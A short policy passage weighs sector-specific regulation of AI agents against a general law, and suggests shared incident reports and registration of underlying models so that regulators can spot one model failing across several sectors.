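Sector regulators often know best what harm to look for. A health regulator already has targets for how long urgent patients should wait, and a financial supervisor can demand trading records. They could apply several of the five options within their own fields without waiting for a general law on agents. The law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents* notes that agents already fall under extensive EU rules, including those on data protection and cybersecurity, so more rules would add to companies' costs.

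The weakness of sector regulation is that a single model may serve banks, clinics and shops. If a flaw made the agents in all three fail on the same day, each regulator would see a problem in its own sector and might not learn for some time that the others had it too. Regulators could discover this sooner by exchanging incident reports. The AI Office could also tell them which of their companies' agents share a model, if providers had to register that information.
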